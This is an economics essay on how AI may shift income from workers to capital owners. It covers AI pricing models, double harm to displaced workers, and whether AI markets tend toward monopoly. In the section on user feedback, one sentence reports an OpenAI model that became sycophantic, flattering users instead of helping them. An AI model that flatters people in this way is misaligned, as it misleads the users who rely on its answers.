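Differences in saving then widen the gap. Two households might each own $1 million of shares in data centres earning 10 per cent a year, with one reinvesting 80 per cent of that income and the other 20 per cent. After 30 years, the first would have about $10 million and the second $1.8 million. After 60 years, the first would be 31 times as rich. According to Trammell and Patel, this process tended to correct itself in the past because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital, which helped people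 who owned little. That correction disappears if capital can produce without workers.

Rich investors can also get better returns. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. A public offering like Anthropic's lets small investors buy shares, but only after years of private growth. Some of the extra return presumably compensates investors for taking risks and tying up their money, so their advantage is smaller than the successful investments suggest.

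Inheritance also matters more. At present, an entrepreneur without family money can overtake an heir. If AI systems do the entrepreneurs' work, the new fortunes go to whoever owns the AI. The heirs of today's owners could then stay rich indefinitely unless they squandered the money, and trusts can stop them from doing that.

This argument does not require market power, but it does require that machines can do nearly everything and that property rights survive for generations. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubts that a world with AI that capable would stay so orderly. His doubt is fair for the very long run, but homes and shares would start to diverge in value well before then.

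### What had happened to pay and jobs by 2026

Labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The series begins in 1947, and the share was 63.9 per cent as recently as early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of income came long before ChatGPT, so AI is not the obvious cause. In businesses outside farming, the share peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Productivity has been growing surprisingly fast, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports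 in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*.

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. By the wage formula above, a drop from 63.9 to 52.8 per cent cuts the average wage by 17 per cent if output per worker stays the same. Output per worker had to rise by 21 per cent to make up for that, and since 2000 it has risen by much more. Workers' share has fallen while total output has grown, as in Nordhaus's model, though both changes have been far smaller.

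In the most recent figures, labour's share fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, while corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, more than five times the previous quarter's increase. This could be an early sign of AI's effects, but it is only one quarter, and these figures fluctuate a lot. They also can't show which harm is responsible, because automation and higher markups both reduce labour's share.

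Unemployment was relatively low, which is evidence that AI had not yet put large numbers of people out of work. It is weaker evidence against capability harm in general, since the translator in the $30 example lost half her pay without becoming unemployed. To detect losses like hers, researchers would have to track the earnings of people in the jobs that AI does best, including those who left.

### Taxes, transfers and public shares

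Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating workers is efficient as well as fair. People who did not yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would want insurance against AI cutting their wages. Nobody sells such insurance, and it is too late to buy it cheaply now that the risk is obvious. Transfers from the winners to the losers serve the same purpose. If people also value work for its own sake, subsidising jobs may be better than just sending cheques.

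Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, and call it "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They admit that it would slow growth, and that investors could move their capital out of any country that imposed it alone. If investments earn 5 per cent a year, an investor who sends all new money abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home, but would need only a year if robot factories earned 100 per cent.

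Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on returns means that investments must earn 8 per cent before tax. Firms therefore build less, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly saving responds to returns. Albrecht counts workers' lost wages but not the transfers the tax could fund. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, a worker's income is the wage plus the revenue from the capital tax, and the tax can compensate workers as long as the supply of capital is not too responsive. If it were perfectly responsive, workers would lose more in wages than they gained from the tax revenue. The objection also weakens as wages become a smaller share of people's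 income, though slower growth would then do more harm.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing fixed resources. But natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that unless their share grows. A tax on large inheritances probably reduces saving by less than a tax on the living. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. It would spread income more evenly, but wealth could keep concentrating.

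A more direct approach is to give the public a share of the capital. Korinek and Stiglitz mention giving workers shares in companies, so that they gain when the owners do. If capital received 80 per cent of national income and a public fund owned a quarter of the capital, the fund could pay out 20 per cent of national income in equal dividends. The government would first have to buy the shares with tax money or require companies to issue them to the fund. The fund would also have to own much more than shares in AI developers, because when AI is sold at cost, its developers earn only an ordinary return, and the largest gains may go to the owners of land or power stations.

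For the same reason, antitrust enforcement would not remove this harm. Korinek and Stiglitz treat it as a remedy for the other source of inequality, the rents that innovators collect when rivals can't enter. In the table, nobody collects such rents, and wages still fall to $25,000. Breaking up the firms that own the machines would leave the same number of machines competing with the same 100 people, and it wouldn't spread ownership either. If a court split a data-centre company with no market power into ten, its shareholders would own shares in ten companies instead of one and be about as rich as before.

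## What happens when AI is sold above cost

In the $30 task, which covered a single sale, the monopolist's markup cost the buyer $12 and made no difference to the worker. In a whole economy, the worker also buys things from businesses that pay for AI, some of those businesses close if AI costs too much, and the monopolist's profit may go to another country. Athey and Scott Morton built their model to study these effects.

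### Two sectors and a foreign supplier

The country in the model has two sectors, and neither exports anything. Sector A produces a single service, such as care work, using skilled and unskilled labour. Sector B contains many firms, perhaps design studios or language schools, each with its own version of a product. People always spend the same share of their income on B.

Each firm in B pays a fixed licence fee, which the government returns to households in equal shares. Because no two firms sell quite the same thing, each can charge more than its running costs. New firms keep opening until that margin only just covers the fee. If the fee doubled and national income stayed the same, half the firms would close.

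A foreign company then offers AI that can do all the unskilled work in sector B. It charges a usage fee, p, for every unit a firm produces with the AI, and a flat access fee, φ. A firm adopts the AI completely or not at all. Once the firms adopt it, their unskilled workers have to find jobs in sector A, which lowers unskilled pay there.

The usage fee makes each product in B more expensive. The access fee acts like a higher licence fee and forces firms to close, so customers have less choice. Households get the licence fee back, but both AI fees leave the country.

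Real AI companies charge in similar ways. Paying by the token is a usage fee. A subscription is closer to an access fee, and UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *When More Means Less* gives ChatGPT's price of $20 per user per month as an example of per-seat pricing. Per-seat pricing only roughly matches an access fee, because the bill grows with the number of staff and would shrink if the AI replaced some of them.

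### The welfare ratio

Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's welfare with AI to its welfare without:

W_AI / W₀ = (m₀ / m_AI)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y_AI / Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ−1))

W is welfare, meaning how much the country's income can buy. The subscript AI marks a value with AI, and 0 marks a value without it. A ratio above 1 means the country is better off with AI.

In the first factor, m is the running cost of producing one unit in sector B, including the usage fee. The exponent α is the share of income people spend on B. If they spend half their income on it, a fall in B's costs affects only half of what they buy.

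The second factor measures the loss of variety. F is the licence fee and φ is the access fee. The factor is 1 if there is no access fee, and it falls as φ rises. σ is the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products, which is high if customers see them as nearly interchangeable. In that case the exponent is small, because customers lose little when a firm closes.

Y is national income, measured by how much of sector A's service it could buy. Its exponent is greater than 1 because extra income lets people buy more and also keeps more firms open. (In an earlier draft, Athey and Scott Morton left out the second effect and gave income an exponent of 1.)

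Suppose that α is 0.5 and σ is 3. The three exponents are then 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25.

| | AI sold at cost | AI sold with high fees |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost in B, relative to no AI | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F / (F + φ) | 1 | 0.8 |
| National income, relative to no AI | 1 | 0.93 |
| Effect of unit cost | × 1.29 | × 1.12 |
| Effect of the access fee on variety | × 1 | × 0.95 |
| Effect of income | × 1 | × 0.91 |
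| Welfare ratio | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The inputs are invented for illustration, including the income ratios, which a full solution of the model would derive from wages and fees.

With these numbers, high fees turn a gain of 29 per cent into a loss of 3 per cent. If income had stayed the same, the country would have gained 6 per cent despite the fees, and it would have broken even with a fall of about 4 per cent. So whether expensive AI leaves the country worse off than no AI depends heavily on the assumed fall in income. Either way, the country is much worse off than with cheap AI, since even a gain of 6 per cent is far below 29 per cent.

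Firms may buy AI even when it makes their country poorer, because each firm compares its AI bill with its wage bill. It ignores that widespread adoption pushes down wages and that money once paid as wages at home now goes abroad as AI fees. Even so, a high price alone is not enough to cause a national loss. In the simplest version of the model, where the country trades both goods at fixed world prices, national income never drops below its level without AI, whatever the supplier charges.

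### How high the fees can go

A firm will refuse the AI if it can do better by going back to human workers. This sets a limit on the usage fee:

p ≤ d × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

Here d is the unit cost for a firm that goes back to people while its rivals keep the AI, and s is the cost of the skilled labour a firm still needs with the AI. Say d is $10, s is $3 and σ is still 3. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge up to $7 a unit. If it also charges an access fee equal to a quarter of the licence fee, the limit falls to $5.94, because a firm that gives up the AI also saves the access fee.

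The wages that matter for d are the ones after displacement. If a unit cost $11.20 to produce before AI and cheaper labour has since brought that down to $10, the supplier has to charge $1.20 less than it otherwise could. (The high-fee column of the table is at this limit: $5.94 plus $3 is about 0.8 times $11.20.)

In the textbook case, a monopolist that sells to a fixed number of firms keeps its usage fee low and takes its profit through the access fee, because only the usage fee discourages firms from using the product. In this model, the access fee also does damage, because it causes some firms to close. The monopolist therefore typically uses both fees and raises them until firms are barely willing to adopt. It would stop earlier if higher fees reduced the country's income, and therefore the country's spending on B, too much. That is more likely if sector A needs skilled and unskilled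 workers in nearly fixed proportions.

Because of this limit, capping one fee achieves little. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $4 when firms were willing to pay $5.94, the supplier can recover the difference by raising the access fee from a quarter of the licence fee to slightly more than all of it. Each product becomes cheaper to make, but 39 per cent of the firms close if wages and national income don't change, and for customers these two effects cancel exactly.

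When the supplier charges the most the limit allows, customers in sector B are no better off than if the firms still employed people at the new, lower wages. Any fall in prices since the AI arrived comes from those lower wages, and the supplier keeps the rest of the saving.

### When displaced workers lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton show that raising the price of AI can hurt the workers it has displaced. These workers' real wages (what their pay can buy) drop when cheap AI arrives and drop again when its supplier raises the price, which they call a "double harm". This contradicts the standard view that people displaced by a technology should want it to be expensive, since a higher price leads businesses to keep more of them.

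In their main model, the second loss is possible because adoption is all or nothing. Raising the usage fee from $4 to $5 brings no unskilled jobs back to sector B, but it makes B's products more expensive. With the numbers in the table, and counting the value of variety, AI reduces the cost of living by 23 per cent if it is sold at cost but by only 4 per cent if fees are high. If a displaced worker's pay has fallen from $100 a day to $70, that $70 buys what $90 used to buy when AI is sold at cost, but only what $73 used to buy when fees are high.

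Expensive AI does help this worker by pushing up unskilled pay. As sector B shrinks, some of its skilled workers move to sector A, where they make unskilled workers more productive. In a care home, for example, an extra nurse makes each assistant more useful. But the worker in the example would need $87 a day to make up for the higher cost of living. The second harm occurs when pay rises too little to cover that higher cost.

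Unskilled workers are more likely to lose from a higher usage fee if people spend a lot on products made with AI, and if sector A can easily substitute skilled and unskilled workers for each other, because extra skilled workers there then do less to raise unskilled pay. If the two are perfect substitutes, any rise in the fee lowers everyone's real wage. In that case, if half of spending goes to sector B and a unit of its output costs $10, an extra dollar on the fee reduces real wages by about 5 per cent. If sector A instead needs the two in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain from the higher fee.

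In the extreme case, however, where unskilled workers could perfectly replace skilled ones in sector A, an influx of unskilled workers would not lower their pay there, and they would have gained from cheap AI. The first harm occurs only if the two kinds of worker are poor substitutes, and the second is strongest when they are good substitutes, so both harms occur together only when they are moderately good substitutes.

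Athey and Scott Morton find that double harm can also arise in the version with world prices. In their example, firms in sector B can choose between three production methods. The table shows what each method needs per unit and when it is the cheapest, assuming both kinds of labour cost 1.

| Method | Skilled labour | Unskilled labour | AI | Cheapest if the price of AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | above 0.33 |
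| Some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Heavy AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 | below 0.28 |

As AI gets cheaper, firms first use it to replace unskilled workers, whose wages drop. When it becomes very cheap, it replaces most skilled workers too, and three-quarters of the labour left in B is unskilled. If the AI supplier then raises its price a little, B shrinks, and unskilled workers bear most of the loss. This holds only if their wages have not recovered by then.

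These results prove that double harm is possible, but nobody has shown that any real economy meets the conditions. Athey and Scott Morton describe their models as "deliberately stylized" and do not fit them to data.

### The case that expensive AI protects workers

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, come closer to the standard view, and they do use American data. They ask how a monopolist should price AI if it cares about more than profit. Their answer modifies the Lerner rule:

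Lerner index = M / elasticity of demand

M is 1 for a firm that wants only profit and 0 for one that sells at cost. Concern for the welfare of the whole economy lowers M, and concern for keeping the labour market stable raises it.

Lehr and Restrepo apply this rule to 525 occupations. For each, they imagine an AI that does the work exactly as well as a person at half the cost. They set the elasticity of demand for each kind of work at 3 and assume that 4 per cent of the affected workers move to other occupations each year. In a job that pays $20 an hour, for example, the AI would cost $10 an hour. Because people and the AI do identical work, the wage equals the AI's price.

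| | Price of an hour's work | Amount of work that customers buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | 1 |
| AI sold at cost | $10 | 8 |
| Profit-maximising monopolist, at launch | about $13 | about 3.5 |
| Profit-maximising monopolist, long run | $15 | about 2.4 |

The price rises over time because the workers are the monopolist's main competitors, and they gradually leave.

Here market power does protect workers, whose pay falls to $13 at first instead of $10, but it costs buyers much more than workers gain. For each hour of work that people did before AI, workers get about $3 more at the launch price than they would if AI were sold at cost. The owner gets about $8 more, and buyers lose about $17. The other $6 is the value of work that buyers would have bought at $10 but don't buy at $13.

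A firm that cares about both profit and labour-market stability charges even more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers. As workers move to other jobs, its price falls towards the profit-maximising one. This could take decades, since if 4 per cent of the remaining workers left the occupation each year, half would still be in it after 17 years.

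Lehr and Restrepo also calculate what a government would choose if it valued welfare and stability equally and could control only the supply of AI. It would set a markup of 7 per cent on AI that competes with the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 per cent on AI that competes with the highest-paid, and would phase out both. The monopolist's markup at launch is about 32 per cent. They conclude that taxing AI sold by a monopolist would be a mistake, because its price is already higher than protecting workers can justify. If competition had brought the price down to cost, a small temporary tax could make sense.

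The justified markups are so low partly because a job's pay is a weak indicator of whether the worker's household is poor. Cashiers have one of the lowest-paid jobs in America, yet the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which is a possible conflict of interest because the paper argues against taxing AI. But the paper also argues that AI companies should charge much less than the price that maximises their profit, which goes against their financial interests.

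The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Lehr and Restrepo's measure of stability counts only changes in pay and by design excludes cheaper products, while the double harm comes from the cost of living. The same markup could therefore raise a displaced worker's pay and still leave the worker able to buy less.

The protection also weakens as AI improves. If the AI could do the $20 job at a cost of $4 an hour, the monopolist would charge about $5.90. Most workers who used to earn $20 would be little better off competing with AI at $5.90 than at $4.

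### Partial adoption and several suppliers

The double-harm result depends heavily on the assumption that adoption is all-or-nothing. Some real firms have awkward customers or old software, while others can hand over most of their work to AI in a month. These differences matter because the monopolist in Athey and Scott Morton's model charges as much as firms will pay. At that price, some real firms would turn the AI down and keep their staff, so expensive AI would save some jobs.

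Lehr and Restrepo's model makes the opposite simplification, that any rise in the price of AI raises the pay of the workers who compete with it. But in the $30 task, the worker was equally badly off at any AI price between $3 and $15. Both kinds of task probably exist. Double harm is most plausible for tasks like the $30 one, where AI is so much cheaper than people that no realistic markup would bring the jobs back.

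The assumption of a single supplier matters at least as much. Lehr and Restrepo extend their model to several identical companies, each of which decides how much to sell given what the others sell. In the $20 job, one company charges about $13 at launch. Two would charge about $11.50 and five about $10.60, close to the $10 cost. A handful of rivals would therefore remove most of the market-power harm, provided their products were good substitutes and they did not all depend on one expensive supplier. More competition would also remove most of the workers' extra $3.

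### If the owners live in the same country

Athey and Scott Morton assume that a country imports its AI, which is realistic for most of the world. Cheap AI may also reduce foreign demand for services that importing countries now export, such as call centres, a loss that the main model leaves out.

The assumption about where the fees go is wrong for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. If the fees went to American shareholders and returned national income to its original level, the welfare ratio in the high-fee column would rise from 0.97 to about 1.06. The country would gain from AI but still miss most of the 29 per cent gain it could have had. The shortfall would come from higher costs and fewer firms, which domestic ownership does not fix.

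The average also wouldn't show who received the money. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their assumption is a useful approximation wherever profits don't circulate widely, even if the owners are domestic. For a displaced worker who owns no shares, a dollar paid to an AI company in San Francisco is almost as much of a loss as a dollar sent abroad. The main differences are that the government can tax the profits and that shareholders spend some of them nearby.

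That spending raises both prices and pay in local services, so a former translator who now waits tables earns more in that job than they otherwise would, but also pays more for local services. This resembles what economists call "Dutch disease", in which a country that discovers oil or gas gets richer but its local services become more expensive. But an oil boom draws workers into the booming industry, while AI pushes them out, so workers are less likely to share in an AI boom through their wages.

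### Catherine Tucker's objection

The MIT economist Catherine Tucker, the paper's discussant at a conference on the economics of AI, wrote the published response, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). She described what she wrote for the conference in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), saying that economists there spent nearly all their time on labour markets and very little on how people would pay for AI.

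Tucker calls it a "double whammy" when workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains that should have compensated them. She thinks this worry assumes that everyone will pay a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit. If advertising funded AI instead, users might pay nothing, and the harm would depend mostly on how much they disliked the adverts.

She gives an example from the late 1990s, when web browsers had menus of "channels" that led to companies such as Disney. People feared that Microsoft would charge these companies heavily for a good position, and that the cost would drive smaller publishers out of business. That fee would have worked just like the access fee in Athey and Scott Morton's model. It never became important, because the channels disappeared and advertising came to pay for much of the web.

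This is a good warning against assuming that today's pricing will last, but it doesn't apply to much of Athey and Scott Morton's model, which focuses on businesses that buy AI to do work. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims is unlikely to get it free in exchange for seeing adverts. Tucker treats sales to businesses as a separate case and says the outcome there depends on how competitive the AI suppliers and their customers are, which is close to Athey and Scott Morton's position. She also said in October 2025 that she had seen no evidence that anyone had worked out how to make advertising pay for generative AI.

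Tucker's more serious challenge is to the idea of a lasting monopoly. She sees little sign so far of large network effects or economies of scale, and she notes that predictions from two years earlier about how hard it would be to enter the market had proved completely wrong. She would watch the cost to customers of switching from one AI supplier to another. In *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI*, Tucker (2024) disclosed that she had consulted for many technology companies.

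### Regulating the fees

If an AI supplier had lasting market power, Athey and Scott Morton's model implies that a government should restrain the usage fee and the access fee together, and also help displaced workers into productive jobs. To help workers, Athey and Scott Morton suggest training, subsidies and more public spending on teaching, nursing and care. Helping workers without restraining the fees would let the supplier charge more, for the same reason that retraining helped the monopolist in the $30 task.

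The model is little help in deciding how low the fees should be, because its supplier has no costs, while a real developer has to recover what it spent on training. Athey and Scott Morton accept that strict limits on fees could weaken the incentive to develop better AI, and leave the right balance to future research.

A regulator would also have to define what it was capping. A developer could respond to a cap on the price per token by offering a worse model at that price, or by requiring a minimum spend that worked like an access fee. Electricity regulators have an easier task, because a kilowatt-hour is the same from one year to the next.

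A small country also faces the risk that a foreign supplier might leave. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that such a country could bargain with what it controls, such as access to its data or its financial system. Its position may weaken over time, though. If local firms forget how to do the work without AI, going back to people becomes more expensive, and the supplier can raise its fees accordingly. If local firms could instead run an open-weight model that did the same work for $2 a unit, no foreign supplier could charge them much more than that, even without a regulator.

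## Does AI tend toward monopoly?

Free open-weight models can hold down a supplier's prices only while someone keeps releasing ones that are nearly as good as the supplier's. Some economists and lawyers doubt that this will last, because they think the cost of building AI favours a single seller. If they are right, the causes of the two harms become hard to separate, since the spending that makes AI more capable would also leave fewer companies able to sell it.

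### The cost condition

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Economists write the condition like this:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

C is the total cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would produce.

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on training a model and $4 on running it for each unit of a million tokens. If customers want a billion units, one firm can supply them for $7 billion. Two firms that split the market equally would each spend $5 billion, or $10 billion together. The extra $3 billion pays for a second model that does the same job as the first.

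If the two models are interchangeable, each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $4. Neither then recovers its $3 billion, and eventually one of them leaves the market. The survivor can charge well over $7 without attracting a newcomer, because a newcomer would expect the price to fall back to $4 once it had paid to train its own model.

The duplication matters less in a larger market. To supply 10 billion units, one firm would spend $43 billion and two would together spend $46 billion, only 7 per cent more. The condition still holds, but a second firm could easily survive if some customers slightly preferred its model.

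The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises his reasoning before disputing it. Training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query keeps falling as use grows. The first product on the market also collects data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. Narechania and his colleague Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to act before a monopoly forms, perhaps by regulating AI companies' prices or building a public competitor. Narechania conceded that developing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, but this looks dated now that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion.

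### A price war proves little

Korinek and Vipra (2024) make a more detailed economic case in *Concentrating Intelligence*, and they start by describing a market that looked nothing like a monopoly. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. On a website where people compare two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked developer's. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

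Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, the textbook price war in which sellers of the same product undercut each other down to marginal cost. They say there would be little reason to worry if this competition continued.

But digital platforms in the early 2000s also went through years of new entrants and heavy losses. Most of those companies eventually gave up, and the survivors began to earn monopoly rents. We would expect a price war in a natural monopoly before the weaker firm leaves, so low prices alone can't show whether AI tends toward monopoly.

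### Training costs and cheap imitation

Korinek and Vipra's main premise is that training costs are high and rising quickly. They cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on computing for leading systems had been roughly tripling every year. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

Suppose customers pay a total of $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $3 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the $30 billion doubles every year, the market can support about three developers after three years.

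Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or revenues will grow faster. So far, revenue has kept up well. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in part of 2026. These figures don't measure the margin over running costs, though. Growth has also been uneven, with Anthropic growing much faster than OpenAI.

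Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap relative to the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and that serving OpenAI's users costs perhaps $5 billion, while the company expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. But the $1 billion covers only one training run. OpenAI's total costs that year were $34 billion, and a good part of the rest presumably went on research, failed experiments and later models. A rival would also have to pay for those to stay at the frontier.

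Their better reply is that rivals can fast-follow, matching the leader's model a few months later for much less money. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting the research that led up to it. Goldstein and Salib argue that following is cheap because the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, and because ability rises slowly with computing power. If using ten times as much computing power cuts a model's errors by 10 per cent, a rival that uses a tenth as much as the leader makes only about 11 per cent more errors.

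At the rate training costs are falling, a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $600 million six months later. Most of a follower's saving must therefore come from accepting a slightly worse model or from learning what the leader did.

Followers can learn from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If they depend on it, leaders can slow them down by blocking it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) describes how American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. Chinese developers then had two quiet months, which critics took as a sign that they had relied on copying. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American models. She Zongming considers this a counterexample to the critics' claim.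 It does suggest that the defences didn't stop fast-following, though nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the model relied on earlier copying.

### Chips, staff and data

Korinek and Vipra also expect scarce inputs to keep newcomers out. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Engineers who can build frontier models take years to train and prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Developers are running out of good public text to train on, and many websites now block the programs that collect it. Companies such as Google and Meta have large stores of their own text.

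Recent history is the best evidence against most of these arguments. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google had money, computers and the transformer, the newly invented design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Korinek and Vipra cite Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. However, these newcomers needed billions of dollars from rich backers, including some of the technology companies they were challenging.

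China is another test of whether scarce chips keep rivals out. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers still produce the best open-weight models and remain close behind the leaders, although the shortage of chips may be one reason they are behind.

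A shortage of engineers does even less to favour a single company, since engineers can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has changed developers' data needs. A model repeatedly attempts problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics questions, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Developers therefore need good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in more than they need human text.

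This weakens the argument about data but strengthens the one about training costs. Problems, environments and the computing to use them are fixed costs, which a company with more customers can spread more widely. Moonshot reports that it gave Kimi K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Followers can evidently do this too, but they have to pay for it.

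### Feedback from users

The two papers are closer on user feedback than their titles suggest. Korinek and Vipra accept that ChatGPT users, unlike social network users, gain little when other people join. They say user data helps but is not the main source of improvement. They also cite Gans's result that a company with fewer users can catch up if extra data quickly becomes less useful. Goldstein and Salib think too much user data can even do damage, citing an OpenAI model that became sycophantic, flattering its users instead of helping them.

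User data may be about to matter more. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in one technical area by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. This seems plausible for long jobs inside companies, because it is harder to build a training environment that simulates an accountant correcting messy books than one that checks a mathematical proof. Goldstein and Salib admit that something like this could happen, but doubt that the amount of data would matter more than well-designed training.

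Customers also supply money, and Todd describes a loop in which this revenue pays for computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. This would favour the leader even if user data were worthless. Investors can break the loop by funding a rival before it has any customers, as they have done several times, but the amounts required keep growing.

### One model for many jobs

Economies of scope arise when producing several things together costs less than producing them separately. If one general model that can do both legal work and translation costs $3 billion to train, while two specialised models would cost $2 billion each, the general model saves $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra expect such savings to be very large.

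These savings favour companies that make general models over specialists. They don't necessarily favour one general company over three, because customers may want different things. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. Many customers could pay for both. These differences are probably the simplest reason to expect several companies to survive, though the reason is weaker if one model becomes better than the others at nearly everything.

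### Owning the whole chain

Vertical integration can make AI cheaper and still reduce competition. Suppose an independent developer has running costs of $4 per sale, and $2 of that is the chip designer's profit. A company that designs its own chips doesn't pay that profit, so its running costs are $2. It could sell at $3.90, which is good for customers, but the independent developer would lose money on every sale at that price. If the independent developer went out of business, the integrated company could then raise its price.

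Korinek and Vipra recognise both effects. They worry that an integrated company could deny its rivals chips, cloud computing or a route to customers, and that exclusive contracts could do the same without a merger.

Goldstein and Salib leave this argument largely unanswered because they chose to study the market for models on its own. They note that Google's chips compete with Nvidia's. But free models don't help much if only one company supplies the computing power to run them.

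### Market power as a reward

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power would be useful. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on innovation. Aghion and Howitt argue that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to keep improving, but not so much that they can't profit from their improvements. Patents are a deliberate compromise between the two, and Goldstein and Salib think a few months' lead in AI works similarly.

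But this reward shrinks if rivals can catch up faster. If a developer spends $3 billion on training and earns $500 million a month above its running costs while it is ahead, it needs a six-month lead to break even. If rivals match it after three months and the price falls to the running cost, it loses $1.5 billion and may not train another model. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the current balance could be close to ideal, but they don't calculate how long a lead would have to be.

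In practice, some customers stay for a while after a rival catches up. Anthropic had about $2 billion a month left after computing costs in the June 2026 quarter, so a short lead can evidently be worth a lot.

Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing for now about a natural monopoly in AI, even if one existed. They particularly oppose regulating AI companies as utilities, because a regulator would have to decide what makes a model good in a field where the leading experts disagree.

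They also imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue but keep only 1 per cent as profit. They think wealth might be more equal in that world than it is today, although they acknowledge that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz's model shows that the owners of scarce resources could take these gains even if no company had market power.

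### How far behind are open-weight models?

If fast-following works, open-weight models should stay close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests. For each leading open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Earlier open models had similar lags at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

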